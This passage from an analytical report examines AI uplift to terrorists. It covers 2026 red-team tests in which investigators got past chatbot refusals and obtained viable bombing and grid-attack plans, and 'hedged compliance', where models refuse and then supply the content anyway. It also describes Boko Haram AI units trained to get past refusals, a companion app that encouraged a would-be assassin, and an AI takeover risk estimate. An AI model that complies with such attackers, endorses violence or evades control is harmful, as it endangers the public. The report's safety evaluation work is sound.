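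The estimate's baseline is a world in which nobody publishes the weights of such models and closed models have good safeguards against helping with biological weapons. If those safeguards were poor, attackers could get much of the same help from closed models, and publishing the weights would add fewer deaths. The estimate also depends heavily on how many people want to cause a pandemic and are competent enough to try. One reader objected that terrorists rarely choose the most damaging attacks available to them. The author agreed that there are few potential bioterrorists, but replied that a probability this low requires only a few slightly competent attempts.

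Aum Shinrikyo's failures with biological weapons are a reason to doubt the estimate, but they do not refute it. Even with an increase of 0.1 or 0.33 points a year, decades could pass in which nothing happens.

The author values each life at $1 million to $10 million, partly to account for the wider economic damage of a pandemic, which puts the annual cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion. The author thinks the ordinary benefits of open models are probably smaller than that, but that publishing the weights would probably still do more good than harm, because it could reduce the danger that much more powerful AI systems escape human control. Researchers outside the big companies could study the models in more depth, and the public would see sooner what AI can do.

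This danger dominates the calculation because the author thinks it is so large. The post estimates the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 percent and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20 percent of humanity, or 1.6 billion people. If publishing weights for a year reduced that total by one part in 16,000, it would save 100,000 lives, offsetting the deaths that publication is estimated to cause. An increase of the same size would double the estimated deaths from publication.

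Nobody can measure an effect that small, so the conclusion depends on a judgement about whether open models help or harm overall. The author admits that they could also speed up the development of dangerous systems. Another reader doubted the main benefit, saying that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and mostly worked with small ones. If so, developers could publish only small models and keep most of the research benefit, at least until small models could help with biological weapons too. The author replied that researchers did use one 70-billion-parameter model and would probably move to bigger ones.

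Someone who thinks an AI takeover is very unlikely should draw the opposite conclusion from the same figures, because little would offset the 100,000 deaths. The author calls open release "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit and does not campaign for it. The author also expects it to become harmful once models can greatly speed up AI research or survive and copy themselves without human help.

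Some of those deaths may be avoidable even if developers publish the weights. The author guesses that filtering virology out of the training data could cut the risk to a half or a third, though an attacker might then train the model on that material. Companies that make DNA to order could also check orders and customers' identities more carefully. The author thinks such checks could remove most of the risk from models that help amateurs, but not from later ones that could help design new weapons.

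## How often current models help with simulated attack planning

In 2026, two organisations posed as would-be attackers to test more directly whether ordinary chatbots would help someone plan a bombing or a shooting. Tests of hacking and biology reveal little about this. Tech Against Terrorism put standard questions to many models, while GAO tried to get complete attack plans from four popular chatbots. Both obtained a lot of help.

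### The pilot benchmark

Tech Against Terrorism published its pilot on July 1, 2026. It had listed about 150 ways that terrorists could misuse AI and tested 26 of them on 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. The developers came from the United States, China, France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates. The organisation graded nearly 2,500 answers, all to single questions in English. If a model refused, the testers did not ask again or try to get past its safeguards.

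Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) found that the models refused outright 57 percent of the time. About a third of all answers gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search would easily find, which is roughly three-quarters of the answers that were not outright refusals. In 15 percent of all answers, the model began by refusing and then supplied the content anyway, which the organisation calls hedged compliance. Anyone who read only the first line would have marked these answers as safe.

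Two of the 27 models had their safeguards removed, and they complied with almost every request. If every model was asked the same number of questions, excluding these two would raise the share of full refusals to about 61 percent and could lower the share of useful answers to about 28 percent.

The testers wrote three versions of each question. One stated a harmful purpose, one gave no purpose, and one presented the user as a researcher. The models complied with 17 percent of the requests that stated a harmful purpose and 42 percent of those that mentioned research, although the technical content was the same.

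The 42 percent figure is hard to judge because a chatbot cannot tell from one sentence whether someone who claims to be a researcher is telling the truth. A terrorist can make that claim, but a model that refused everyone who made it would be of little use to historians or police trainers.

The 17 percent compliance rate is harder to excuse, because these users had said they wanted to cause harm. But it probably overstates how often ordinary models help such people. If the stripped models complied equally often whatever purpose users stated, they would account for about 7 of the 17 points, and the other 25 models would have complied about 11 percent of the time. On the same assumption, mentioning research would have raised compliance among those 25 models to about 38 percent, so the stated purpose would affect compliance even more than the published figures suggest.

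### The web-search comparison

A detailed answer may add nothing to what is already public, so Tech Against Terrorism had an automated system search the web for the same questions and collect what a competent person could have found in a similar time. Testers graded how far each model's answer went beyond those search results. On explosives and CBRN weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went further, and nine gave accurate content that someone could act on.

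This makes the pilot more informative than a count of refusals, but the result depends on how well the automated system searched, because a poor search makes any model look useful. Extremists also have manuals and private channels that a general search may miss. A model needed only one answer that beat the search to be counted among the 15, which may include the two stripped models.

Experts quoted in *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* pointed out that a would-be terrorist can find bomb-making information fairly easily without AI. One of them, Neves, who works for the counter-extremism organisation Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese developer of the Kimi models), asked whether what AI provides makes a qualitative difference. Comparing a model's text with search results can't answer that question, because the difference depends on what a person manages to do with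 each.

Tech Against Terrorism also defines uplift broadly. Its definition includes helping someone reach a goal faster or more reliably, as well as helping them reach one they otherwise couldn't. A model can therefore provide uplift even if it only organises facts that were already public.

### Which questions models refused

The models refused about 80 percent of the questions about explosives but only about a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons and acquiring firearms. They complied with roughly two-thirds of requests about avoiding detection and using AI agents to plan or carry out tasks. Tech Against Terrorism thinks developers built their safeguards around the questions they expected people to ask. That is plausible, since bomb-making is probably the first example most people think of.

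Some of these gaps are more serious than others. An answer about knives usually gives an attacker little extra help. Chemical weapons require much more knowledge, and a written answer could matter more if Danzig is right that a trained person can make them by following a recipe.

The pilot provides little evidence on individual topics. It collected about 92 answers from each model, covering about 31 questions in three versions each. With 26 topics, there was little more than one question per topic, so an unusually easy or hard question could change a topic's result considerably. The contrast between explosives and other weapons is probably real because it appears across several topics, but small differences between topics mean little.

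### Open and closed models in the pilot

Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, a model from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. China's MiniMax was close behind. The two stripped models and two from the French company Mistral ranked lowest. Tech Against Terrorism concluded that whether a model was open or closed did not separate the safer models from the less safe ones.

The pilot included only four closed models, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between open-weight and closed models. But Falcon3's high rank is good evidence that a developer can release an open-weight model that refuses well. The ranking applies to models as their developers released them, not to copies whose safeguards have been removed.

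### The October run

In October 2026 Tech Against Terrorism gave CBS News the results of a much larger run, in which it had put hundreds of requests to more than 130 models. Some requests began by stating plainly that the user was a terrorist who intended to cause mass harm. Three in five models failed, meaning that they gave at least one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100 on the benchmark.

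The first part of this rule is very strict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model handles 199 out of every 200 mass-casualty questions safely. If testers asked it 200 questions, it would have about a 63 percent chance of giving at least one unsafe answer and failing. A group of equally safe models could therefore have a failure rate close to three in five. With only 50 questions, each model's chance of failing would be about 22 percent. The rule is still defensible because an attacker may need only one useful answer, but it puts a model that gives one unsafe answer in the same category as a model that helps with everything.

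The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026) reports that every safeguard-stripped model failed. The overall failure rate therefore also depends on how many stripped models the sample included. If 30 of 130 models were stripped, for example, 48 of the other 100 would have failed. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, scored 97 in its ordinary form and about 3 in a stripped version.

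Meta responded that its models undergo safety evaluations and that its policies prohibit harmful or illegal uses. Hugging Face said that it regularly moderates content that violates its policies, but that some of the report's recommendations could undermine open research. Neither company disputed the scores in its response.

The October result does not show that models had become worse since July, because the pilot's main figure was a share of answers and the October figure is a share of models. A model that gave dangerous help in one answer out of a hundred would barely have changed the pilot's figure but could fail the October test.

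### GAO's covert tests

At the request of Senator Maggie Hassan, the ranking member of Congress's Joint Economic Committee, GAO studied how a malicious actor could use commercially available AI to threaten national security and cause economic harm. In spring 2026, GAO randomly assigned each of the four most-used AI platforms (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) to one of two scenarios. Two platforms received requests about a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two received requests about an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm.

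GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that all four produced feasible information for an attack, each in less than 12 hours. Both bomb plans included a building, a city, and an exact date and time. The grid plans identified particular substations, and one suggested a season for the attack.

Every platform at some point refused a request, removed information or suspended an account, but the investigators got past these safeguards with common techniques. GAO assigned letters to the platforms at random and did not disclose which platform produced which plan, so readers cannot use its results to rank the four companies.

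GAO checked whether the plans were viable through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, who also helped it decide which parts it could safely check. One expert was a bomb squad commander at a large city's fire department, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). These checks are stronger evidence than a grader's impression that an answer looks dangerous. But checking a plan is much easier than carrying it out, and GAO did not build a bomb or attack a substation.

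GAO ran the experiment once on each platform. Even if investigators had a 50 percent chance of success on each test, they would have about a 6 percent chance of succeeding on all four. The result shows that a determined tester could often get a plan from popular chatbots that spring, but four tests are too few to establish a precise success rate.

### Old information in a few hours

GAO found that the platforms provided no new information but combined existing information into viable plans within hours, work that would otherwise have taken weeks or months. This is the study's most useful finding on marginal uplift, and both sides of that dispute can cite it.

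Saving weeks of planning fits the view of Glazzard and colleagues that AI makes extremists more efficient without giving them new abilities. It can still matter, because it leaves less time for a lone actor to give up and for relatives or police to notice. The effect on total preparation time depends on what else the attacker has to do. A chatbot cannot shorten a delivery time or give someone practice with a weapon, so a plan that takes hours to write may still take months to carry out.

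GAO did not set out to measure precisely how much time AI saved. That would have required a second team doing the same task without AI, and the result would depend on the team's experience. An investigator who already knows how to find public records might save days, while a teenager who doesn't know where to start might save months or might never have finished without AI. GAO notes that the time needed to get results from a chatbot varies with the topic and the user's experience.

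An article from GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, reaches a similar conclusion from tests that the AI safety company Alice ran in February 2026. The testers posed as a lone individual seeking help with CBRN weapons and explosives. The article argues that such information is often already online and that AI makes it easier to act on. But it goes beyond its evidence in concluding that would-be attackers' ability no longer reliably lags behind their intent. Alice tested what models would provide, and a person's ability also depends on materials, practice and nerve.

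In response to GAO's findings, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said that they test their systems continually and use several layers of safeguards, and that they had improved their models and safeguards since GAO's tests. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's IT and cybersecurity audits, acknowledged that the companies were still researching this area but told reporters that the technology "can be dangerous" in its current state.

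### Who decides what counts as help

An earlier test shows how much results depend on a test's design. In November and December 2025, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN posed as 13-year-old boys planning school shootings, assassinations and synagogue bombings. The ten chatbots they tested gave "actionable assistance" in about 75 percent of responses and discouraged violence in 12 percent, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Claude discouraged violence in 76 percent, so the other nine averaged about 5 percent.

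Much of what counted as assistance was ordinary information, such as the campus maps ChatGPT offered when a user asked about school violence. Gizmodo's *AI chatbots are mostly helpful when planning public acts of violence* reports that Claude refused to say where to buy knives in Dublin because the user had previously asked about revenge on bullies, school stabbings and a map of a particular school. Claude refused to give actionable help in 49 of 72 cases.

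Asked on its own, the question about knives would look like a shopping query, and a good model would answer it. After the earlier messages, answering would be a serious failure, even though the user could find a shop's address with a web search. The test is therefore good evidence about whether chatbots notice a user drifting towards violence, but weak evidence about marginal uplift. Tech Against Terrorism's single questions have roughly the opposite strengths.

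| Test | What testers did | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN, late 2025 | Posed as teenagers in 18 scenarios on 10 chatbots | Responses that gave actionable assistance | About 75 percent |
| Tech Against Terrorism pilot, July 2026 | Asked 27 models single questions with three stated purposes | Answers that gave usable help beyond a web search | About a third |
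| Tech Against Terrorism, October 2026 | Put hundreds of requests to more than 130 models | Models with one complete mass-casualty answer or a score below 90 | Three in five |
| GAO, spring 2026 | Used common techniques to get past the safeguards of 4 platforms | Platforms that produced a viable attack plan | All four |

Each of these rates depends on which questions the testers chose and where they drew the line between harmless and harmful answers, so none is the true rate at which AI helps terrorists.

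Tech Against Terrorism wrote the list of misuses and the rules for its benchmark. It also campaigns for developers to test for terrorist misuse before release and offers to help them use its list. It knows the subject well and paid for the pilot itself, but it has an interest in results that make such testing look necessary. AI companies have the opposite interest when they grade their own models. Graders with no ties to either could mark a sample of the same answers without knowing which model wrote them, and how much the grades differed would show how much the results depend on judgement.

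The Christchurch Call Foundation, which works against terrorist content online, and Digital Public Square are testing how chatbots handle simulated conversations about radicalisation. According to Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, outside experts helped define the grading rules, and the project will compare AI graders with human ones. Such comparisons matter more as benchmarks grow, because people cannot easily read tens of thousands of answers from more than 130 models.

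### What "lower bound" means

Tech Against Terrorism calls its pilot figures a conservative floor because the testers asked each question once and didn't try to get past refusals. GAO's results support this for persistent users, since all four platforms showed resistance but eventually complied. A would-be attacker who keeps rewording a request will probably get more help than one who gives up after one try.

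However, the danger could be lower than these figures suggest. The pilot tested 26 misuses out of about 150, and models may handle some of the others more safely. Graders may also overrate how useful an answer would be in practice. Most importantly, an answer causes no physical harm until someone acts on it, and the share of harmful requests that lead to an attack may be tiny.

These tests also leave out the risk that a real plotter takes by persisting. An investigator whose account is suspended can record the suspension as a result and carry on, but a plotter might worry that the company had told the police, and either give up or switch to an open-weight model. Single-question tests measure only the model's answers, so they don't show whether a closed service would spot a dangerous user later.

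### A plan without an attacker

Hassan told ABC News that the information GAO obtained "could be deadly in the hands of a terrorist." Whether it would be deadly depends heavily on the terrorist. A lone actor usually can't ask a bomb squad commander whether a plan makes sense, as GAO's investigators could, so some would follow bad advice and others would distrust good advice.

Unlike most attackers, the testers were also patient and unafraid, and getting an answer was their job. But a committed extremist might spend months on what GAO did in less than 12 hours, and might know more about weapons than the investigators did. Simulations cannot show which kind of user is more common. Human trials, in which volunteers attempt a task with or without AI, come closer to measuring AI's effect on people's ability, but they do not measure intent either.

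Tech Against Terrorism's October report found no evidence that terrorist or extremist groups were using the models it tested, apart from one extremist chatbot. Groups may still be using them undetected, because private use of a downloaded model leaves little for outsiders to find. But the lack of evidence is a reason to treat the failure rate as evidence about the models' safeguards rather than about what terrorists are doing.

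Companies say their models refuse to help with violence, but in 2026 outside testers repeatedly obtained such help, sometimes after openly stating a harmful purpose. Developers can't reasonably blame this on how hard it is to predict terrorists' behaviour.

### How quickly the results age

Between GAO's tests in the spring and their publication in November, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic released Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. In OpenAI's tests, Astra resisted attempts to get past its refusals far better than GPT-5.5 did, so a team that repeated GAO's work on ChatGPT now might need much longer than 12 hours, or might fail.

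Frequent releases make independent tests go out of date quickly, even if each new model is safer. By the time investigators have run a test, checked the plans, heard from the companies and removed dangerous details, the public is using different models. The companies' assurances that they have fixed the problem are then more recent than any outside evidence. GAO could narrow this gap by repeating its tests after each major release, since it has already designed the scenarios.

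Repeating a fixed set of questions would also help show whether safeguards improve from one release to the next. Testers would have to keep the questions secret so that developers could not train models on them. They would also have to add questions as terrorists' methods changed, and report results for the old and new questions separately so that harder questions were not mistaken for weaker safeguards.

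Results for open-weight models stay relevant longer. Meta released the Llama 3.1 family in 2024, and people can still download both the ordinary 8B model and copies with its safeguards removed.

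## What terrorists have done with AI so far

Simulated plots show what a chatbot will provide, but not whether terrorists ask for it or manage to use it. Evidence of real use comes mostly from interviews with former members of one jihadist movement, and from police and court records about individuals. This evidence leaves little doubt that some terrorists now use AI to prepare attacks, but it is far less certain how much more dangerous this has made them.

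### Boko Haram's AI units

The fullest account of terrorists using AI concerns Boko Haram, a jihadist movement based in northeast Nigeria. Its conflict with the region's governments has killed about 43,000 people and displaced about 3.1 million, according to ASIS's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. UNIDIR's *Boko Haram Mapping an Evolving Armed Constellation* (2024) explains that the movement has had two rival factions since 2016 and that they operate very differently. One is Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which belongs to Islamic State's global network, and the other is known as JAS.

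Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of the two factions for a study published in July 2026. The former members said their groups had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*.

Former ISWAP members said that foreign operatives came to their camps between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders to use AI. One session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and fighters from across the faction's territory. The trainers handed out laptops, set up accounts, taught commanders how to phrase requests and get past refusals, and helped with problems afterwards. Islamic State also paid for subscriptions and gave some of the training online, ASIS reports. Former JAS members said that other jihadist contacts had trained them.

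Both factions then set up AI units of five to 20 people, which can keep working after losing a member. Most fighters could not use the tools themselves, so they passed questions to a commander or the unit, who asked a chatbot and sent back advice. Juelich told the news agency AFP that the factions had "really institutionalised" AI, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*.

Before attacks, the units asked AI for help identifying captured military equipment, repairing weapons and improving explosives. During operations they asked how to adjust their tactics, and afterwards they reviewed what had gone wrong. Some former members said AI had made their bombs more powerful, or less likely to kill their own fighters, and had helped them build better armed drones. Their work on captured equipment closely resembles Brobst's hypothetical case of the heavy machine gun.

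ISWAP fighters used AI for some more ordinary questions, such as how to jump motorcycles over the trenches that protect army bases. Eighteen people died in training and eight made the jump, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. AI did not replace trial and error in this case, although a former fighter told Juelich that "trial and error can kill you" and that AI "gives you accuracy", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026).

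### How much the interviews can establish

There are good reasons to believe the core of these accounts. Juelich said in MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that she had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade and still had to build trust before people would talk about AI. Members of two rival factions described similar units. They also mentioned routine details, such as who managed the subscriptions, that someone trying to impress a researcher would be less likely to invent.

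The accounts are still recollections by people who have left the group. The use they described dates mainly from 2024, and Juelich says she held the interviews in summer 2025 and early 2026. (Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates most of the interviews to 2023 and 2024, but her own account is the better authority.) After a year or more, a former fighter may remember a chatbot's best advice and forget its mistakes. The interviewees were mid-level commanders and technical specialists, according to ADF Magazine, which the US military's Africa Command publishes. They were well placed to know about the group's use of AI, but their accounts cannot show what share of its attacks involved AI.

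Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the factions' abilities, and she does not claim that it enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. ASIS quotes a passage from her study that comes close to that claim. It describes how AI-assisted improvements in recruitment, intelligence and procurement together "enabled complex operations", such as coordinated drone attacks on several sites, that no single improvement would have allowed. The passage does not rule out that the group could have made these improvements without AI.

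The claimed gains also have other possible causes. One former fighter said that the group once sent 200 men into battle and lost 60, and that it learned from AI that sending only 20 sometimes makes sense. Commanders might have learned the same lesson from losing 60 men. Foreign jihadists were also visiting the camps at the time, and one of them brought the laptop. Similar visitors had long passed on weapons skills, drone knowledge and battlefield tactics, so former members may credit the chatbot with something a visitor taught them.

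Recorded drone strikes worldwide rose 115-fold between 2018 and 2025, according to Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning*. Much of that period came before the first popular chatbots, so Boko Haram would probably have improved its drones somewhat without AI.

The groups' willingness to commit people to AI and risk detection is indirect evidence that they found it useful. A unit of 20 people takes members away from an armed group's other work, and each account gives investigators another way to find the group. But terrorists can misjudge a technology for years, as Aum Shinrikyo did with biological weapons.

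Some former members said they were open to using weapons that could cause mass casualties. The factions had so far used AI only for conventional attacks, so these remarks are evidence of intent but provide little evidence of whether a chatbot could have helped with such weapons.

AI companies responded that their safeguards had improved significantly since 2024. Juelich did not test whether the groups' methods would still work, but OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra support the companies' claim. ASIS calls it debatable, partly because the Future of Life Institute, a safety organisation, found that the companies' safety commitments had mostly weakened since 2025. Weaker commitments are poor evidence against the claim, because a company can abandon a promise and still train its models to refuse more reliably.

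### Why Hegghammer saw so little use

In an unpublished working paper from 2026, Thomas Hegghammer, a leading scholar of jihadism, observed that jihadists did not appear to be using generative AI and suggested that they had no operational need for it. However, one of Juelich's interviewees said of AI that "we used it a lot".

The period alone cannot explain the difference. Boko Haram was using AI before Hegghammer wrote, so that explanation would require the group to have stopped just as the models were improving. The order of publication may matter more. Other researchers were citing Hegghammer's observation by May 2026, two months before Juelich's study came out, and there was little public evidence of what the factions were doing until the study appeared.

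Location explains more, because it affects how many technical problems attackers face. Boko Haram regularly faces such problems because it fights national armies, captures equipment it does not recognise and attacks fortified bases. Someone in Europe who plans to stab strangers faces few of them. Hegghammer's point about need may therefore be right about many jihadists but wrong about large insurgent groups.

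Differences in method are probably the main reason for the disagreement. Researchers can find propaganda online, but the AI units in Nigeria worked out of public view, and even most fighters had no access to the tools. Anyone who relied on jihadists' public posts would have missed these units. Hegghammer's paper is unpublished, so it is hard to tell what his observation is based on. If he also interviewed insurgents about AI and they denied using it, the disagreement would be much harder to resolve.

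In late 2025, researchers differed in emphasis when describing terrorists' adoption of AI. In September, Wells's *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (2025) set out to explain why it was relatively slow. Two months later, the Middle East Media Research Institute, which monitors jihadist media, published a 117-page report on jihadists' growing use of AI for propaganda, recruitment and operations. Swindle's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created ‘New Era of Terrorism,’ Study Reveals* (2025) describes the report's conclusions. The two accounts are compatible, because adoption can be slower than governments feared and still be growing.

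Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, said in July 2025 that terrorists were using AI "to accelerate existing activities rather than revolutionise their operational capabilities" (ADF Magazine, 2026). The interviews from Nigeria mostly fit this description. An insurgency that already kills many people can cause a great deal of harm by doing the same things faster.

### Islamic State's advice to its followers

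OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Six days later, a frequent user of a chat server run by Islamic State claimed to have asked the free version how best to establish the caliphate, according to CREST, a British centre for research on security threats. The question is so broad that the answer probably helped nobody, but terrorist supporters can start trying to use a new model within days of its release.

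By March 2025 a supporter's account had released an AI-generated video in which a digital presenter explained how to make a bomb. The instructions themselves may have come from an old manual, in which case the video would make existing knowledge easier to follow without adding to it.

A foundation linked to Islamic State has also told followers that AI is already shaping war, business and identity, and advised them on protecting themselves from deepfakes, surveillance and data collection. Asia Times reported that other jihadist groups ridiculed the foundation for presenting this advice as religious. The foundation then dropped the religious label, apparently because jihadists distrust machine-made religious material, but kept the guidance.

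Much of this public advice is defensive, so it is weaker evidence of attack planning than the private training in Nigeria. Juelich suggests that Islamic State has probably given similar training to its other affiliates, because it runs them as an integrated network. This inference is reasonable, but her interviews cover only one part of the network.

### Individuals and small cells

Police and courts have described several cases in which someone consulted a chatbot before an attack. In the cases with the clearest public records, people wanted different things from the chatbot.

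On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail at Windsor Castle, where he had come with a crossbow to kill Queen Elizabeth. Over about three weeks, he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a "girlfriend" on the companion app Replika, which responded approvingly when he said he was an assassin. His motive was partly political, since he wanted revenge for a massacre by British troops in India in 1919, but the court convicted him under an old treason law instead of a terrorism law.

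The app encouraged Chail but gave him almost no technical help. A friend could have done the same, although Chail may never have told one about his plan. The prosecution showed that he had already applied for military and police jobs that might bring him close to the royal family, so the chatbot did not give him the idea. It could still have made him more likely to go through with it, which is the kind of influence that worries Tech Against Terrorism. Chail was using a model far weaker than today's, almost a year before ChatGPT came out.

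The best-known American case is the explosion outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas on January 1, 2025. Matthew Livelsberger, a serving special forces soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck just before it blew up. Seven other people had minor injuries. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and ammunition while preparing. OpenAI said ChatGPT's responses had included information already available online and warnings against harmful or illegal activity.

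In notes that included political complaints, Livelsberger called the explosion a wake-up call and denied that it was terrorism. The FBI concluded that it appeared to be the suicide of a veteran with post-traumatic stress disorder. It is at most a borderline case of terrorism, because it is not clear that he wanted to frighten or coerce anyone. ChatGPT also probably gave him little additional help, since the information was public and a special forces soldier is unusually well prepared to find and use it. OpenAI had an interest in saying that the information was public, but the police did not identify anything in the answers that he could have learned only from ChatGPT.

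The May 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, fits the definition of terrorism better. The bomber, Guy Bartkus, thought people should not be born without their consent, and the FBI called the attack terrorism. The explosion killed him and injured four other people. According to the federal complaint against Daniel Park, his alleged accomplice, Bartkus had used an AI chat application to research powerful explosives.

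According to the complaint, Bartkus also had help from Park, who sent him large quantities of a key ingredient and stayed at his home for about two weeks, where they experimented in the garage. The FBI said that Park had a bomb recipe similar to the one used in Oklahoma City. Bartkus therefore had instructions, materials and a partner without the chatbot, though the chatbot may have saved him time or filled in a gap.

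In November 2025 a car exploded near the Red Fort in Delhi and killed more than ten people. A cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the attack, according to McElroy's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026). The cell was organised, and its alleged members included several doctors. Indian police said they had seized about 2,900 kilograms of bomb-making material, which ChatGPT could not have obtained for the group. It is unclear from McElroy's account what ChatGPT's answers contained or what the cell already knew, so we can't tell whether the answers improved the bomb.

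More cases of terrorists and extremists using AI are appearing. *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) describes a sharp rise during that year. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, has identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI* opens with the case of a teenager arrested in Montreal in August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police allege that the teenager used AI in the potential planning, but they have released few details, so the AI's contribution is not yet publicly known.

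One would expect such cases to increase even if AI made no difference to attackers, because far more people use chatbots than in 2022, including people who plan attacks, and police now know to look for the conversations. To show that chatbots were making attacks more common, researchers would also need to know how many plots did not involve AI.

### Counting cases and deaths

Tech Against Terrorism publishes the most widely quoted count. By July 1, 2026, its incident tracker included more than 30 public cases in which AI had acted as "an operational assistant". These cases involved at least 11 AI tools, and the organisation links them to more than 70 deaths.

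The announcement of the tracker doesn't list the cases or give rules for including them. It says the tracker covers mass violence as well as terrorism and violent extremism, so a school shooter with no political cause could count. That scope makes sense for a group studying how chatbots help people kill, but it makes the total unsuitable as a count of AI-assisted terrorism. It is also unclear how much help from AI a case must involve, so someone who asked a chatbot for a map and someone who spent weeks designing a bomb with one might each count as one case.

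The better-documented cases show how differently an attack can affect the number of deaths.

| Case | Official view | AI service | Deaths other than attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsor Castle, 2021 | Treason offence | Replika | 0 |
| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Apparent suicide | ChatGPT | 0 |
| Palm Springs, May 2025 | Terrorism | Not named in the complaint | 0 |
| Delhi, November 2025 | Terrorism | ChatGPT | More than 10 |
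| Montreal, August 2026 | Alleged extremist plot | Not disclosed | 0 |

A few deadly attacks can therefore account for most of the total. If the tracker includes the Delhi bombing, that attack alone accounts for at least a seventh of the 70 deaths. Adding or removing one or two such attacks would change the total a great deal.

AI also did not necessarily cause the deaths in cases where it was used. It caused none of them if the attacker would have killed the same people without a chatbot, and contributed to all of them if the attack would never have happened without one. If, to use invented numbers, AI raised each attack's chance of success from 80 to 90 percent and changed nothing else, about one in nine of the deaths would be due to AI, or roughly eight out of 70. Nobody knows the real percentages, and they surely differ from case to case.

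The total could also greatly undercount cases. Tech Against Terrorism published it nine days before Juelich's study. Adding every attack on which a Boko Haram AI unit had advised might raise the number of linked deaths by hundreds, but it would give no better evidence of how many of those people would otherwise have lived. The tracker is useful for showing that terrorists have used many AI tools in their operations, but it should not be used to estimate how many people AI has killed.

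### Mostly ordinary chatbots

Every tool that HSToday lists from the Nigerian interviews is a mainstream chatbot that a company hosts, rather than an open-weight model that users run themselves. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok gave access to closed models. Meta and DeepSeek publish the weights of many of their models, but people who use their chatbots still send requests to the company. Chail, Livelsberger and the Delhi cell also used hosted services.

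This sample is biased because police are more likely to discover conversations on a company's service than those on a private computer. The bias is smaller in Juelich's interviews because former members could have described a downloaded model as easily as a ChatGPT account. Terrorists therefore do not seem to have mainly used open-weight models so far, though some use has probably gone unnoticed.

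The factions had little reason to run their own models. Former members described refusals as manageable. If one service refused, they could ask another, and they switched accounts when a company blocked one or it became risky to use. If each of six services independently refused a dangerous request 90 percent of the time, at least one would answer about 47 percent of the time. The real figure would be lower if the services tended to refuse the same requests, but what a group can get when it can try several services still depends mainly on the weakest safeguards among them.

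Juelich wants companies to test their safeguards against trained groups that share methods, switch accounts and keep coming back. Most existing tests imitate one person using one service. A company could also look for accounts that ask related questions or share a payment method, which might help it spot an AI unit even if each request looked harmless. But unless companies cooperated, none would see what the same unit was asking elsewhere.

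These cases are also weak evidence for the complaint that developers now test too quickly. For much of 2024, paying ChatGPT users mainly had GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the two OpenAI models known to have had the longest outside testing. Boko Haram's units apparently still got useful answers from chatbots. Longer testing might have found more faults, but developers already knew about weaknesses in the safeguards of that period.

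Terrorists may not keep using hosted chatbots. CSIS expects them to rely on whatever commercial, open-source and other tools are widely available. If closed models become much harder to misuse, models with their safeguards removed will become more attractive, and an AI unit with its own laptops, money and outside trainers is better placed to run one than a lone actor. If a group made that switch, AI companies would lose their best chance of noticing it, even though their own services had become safer.

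## How much AI adds to an attacker's ability, and why this is hard to measure

Former Boko Haram members credited AI with improving the group's bombs and drones, but nobody knows how well the group would have done without it. Researchers have to compare people who have a tool with similar people who don't to find out what it adds. They have done this mainly in biology and with beginners. AI helped the beginners a great deal with work on a computer, but much less, if at all, in a laboratory. There is hardly any evidence of this kind for guns and bombs.

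### Uplift and expected harm

Marginal uplift is the difference between two probabilities:

U = p₁ − p₀

Uplift is p₁ − p₀, where p₁ is an attacker's chance of success with AI and p₀ is the same attacker's chance without it. If AI raises the chance from 10 to 12 percent, the uplift is two percentage points. Researchers often report the ratio instead, which here is 1.2. A ratio can sound alarming when both chances are tiny, since going from one in a million to three in a million is a threefold increase.

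Nobody can observe the same person's chance of success both with and without AI. A randomised trial gets around this by randomly assigning people to a group with AI or a group without it, then comparing how many in each succeed. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word does not specify a study's design, what the study estimates or whether AI helped or hurt. Saving a day, writing a better plan and completing an experiment can all count as uplift, but they are very different achievements.

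Uplift is only one part of what matters to the public. The harm to expect over a year is

H = N × p × h

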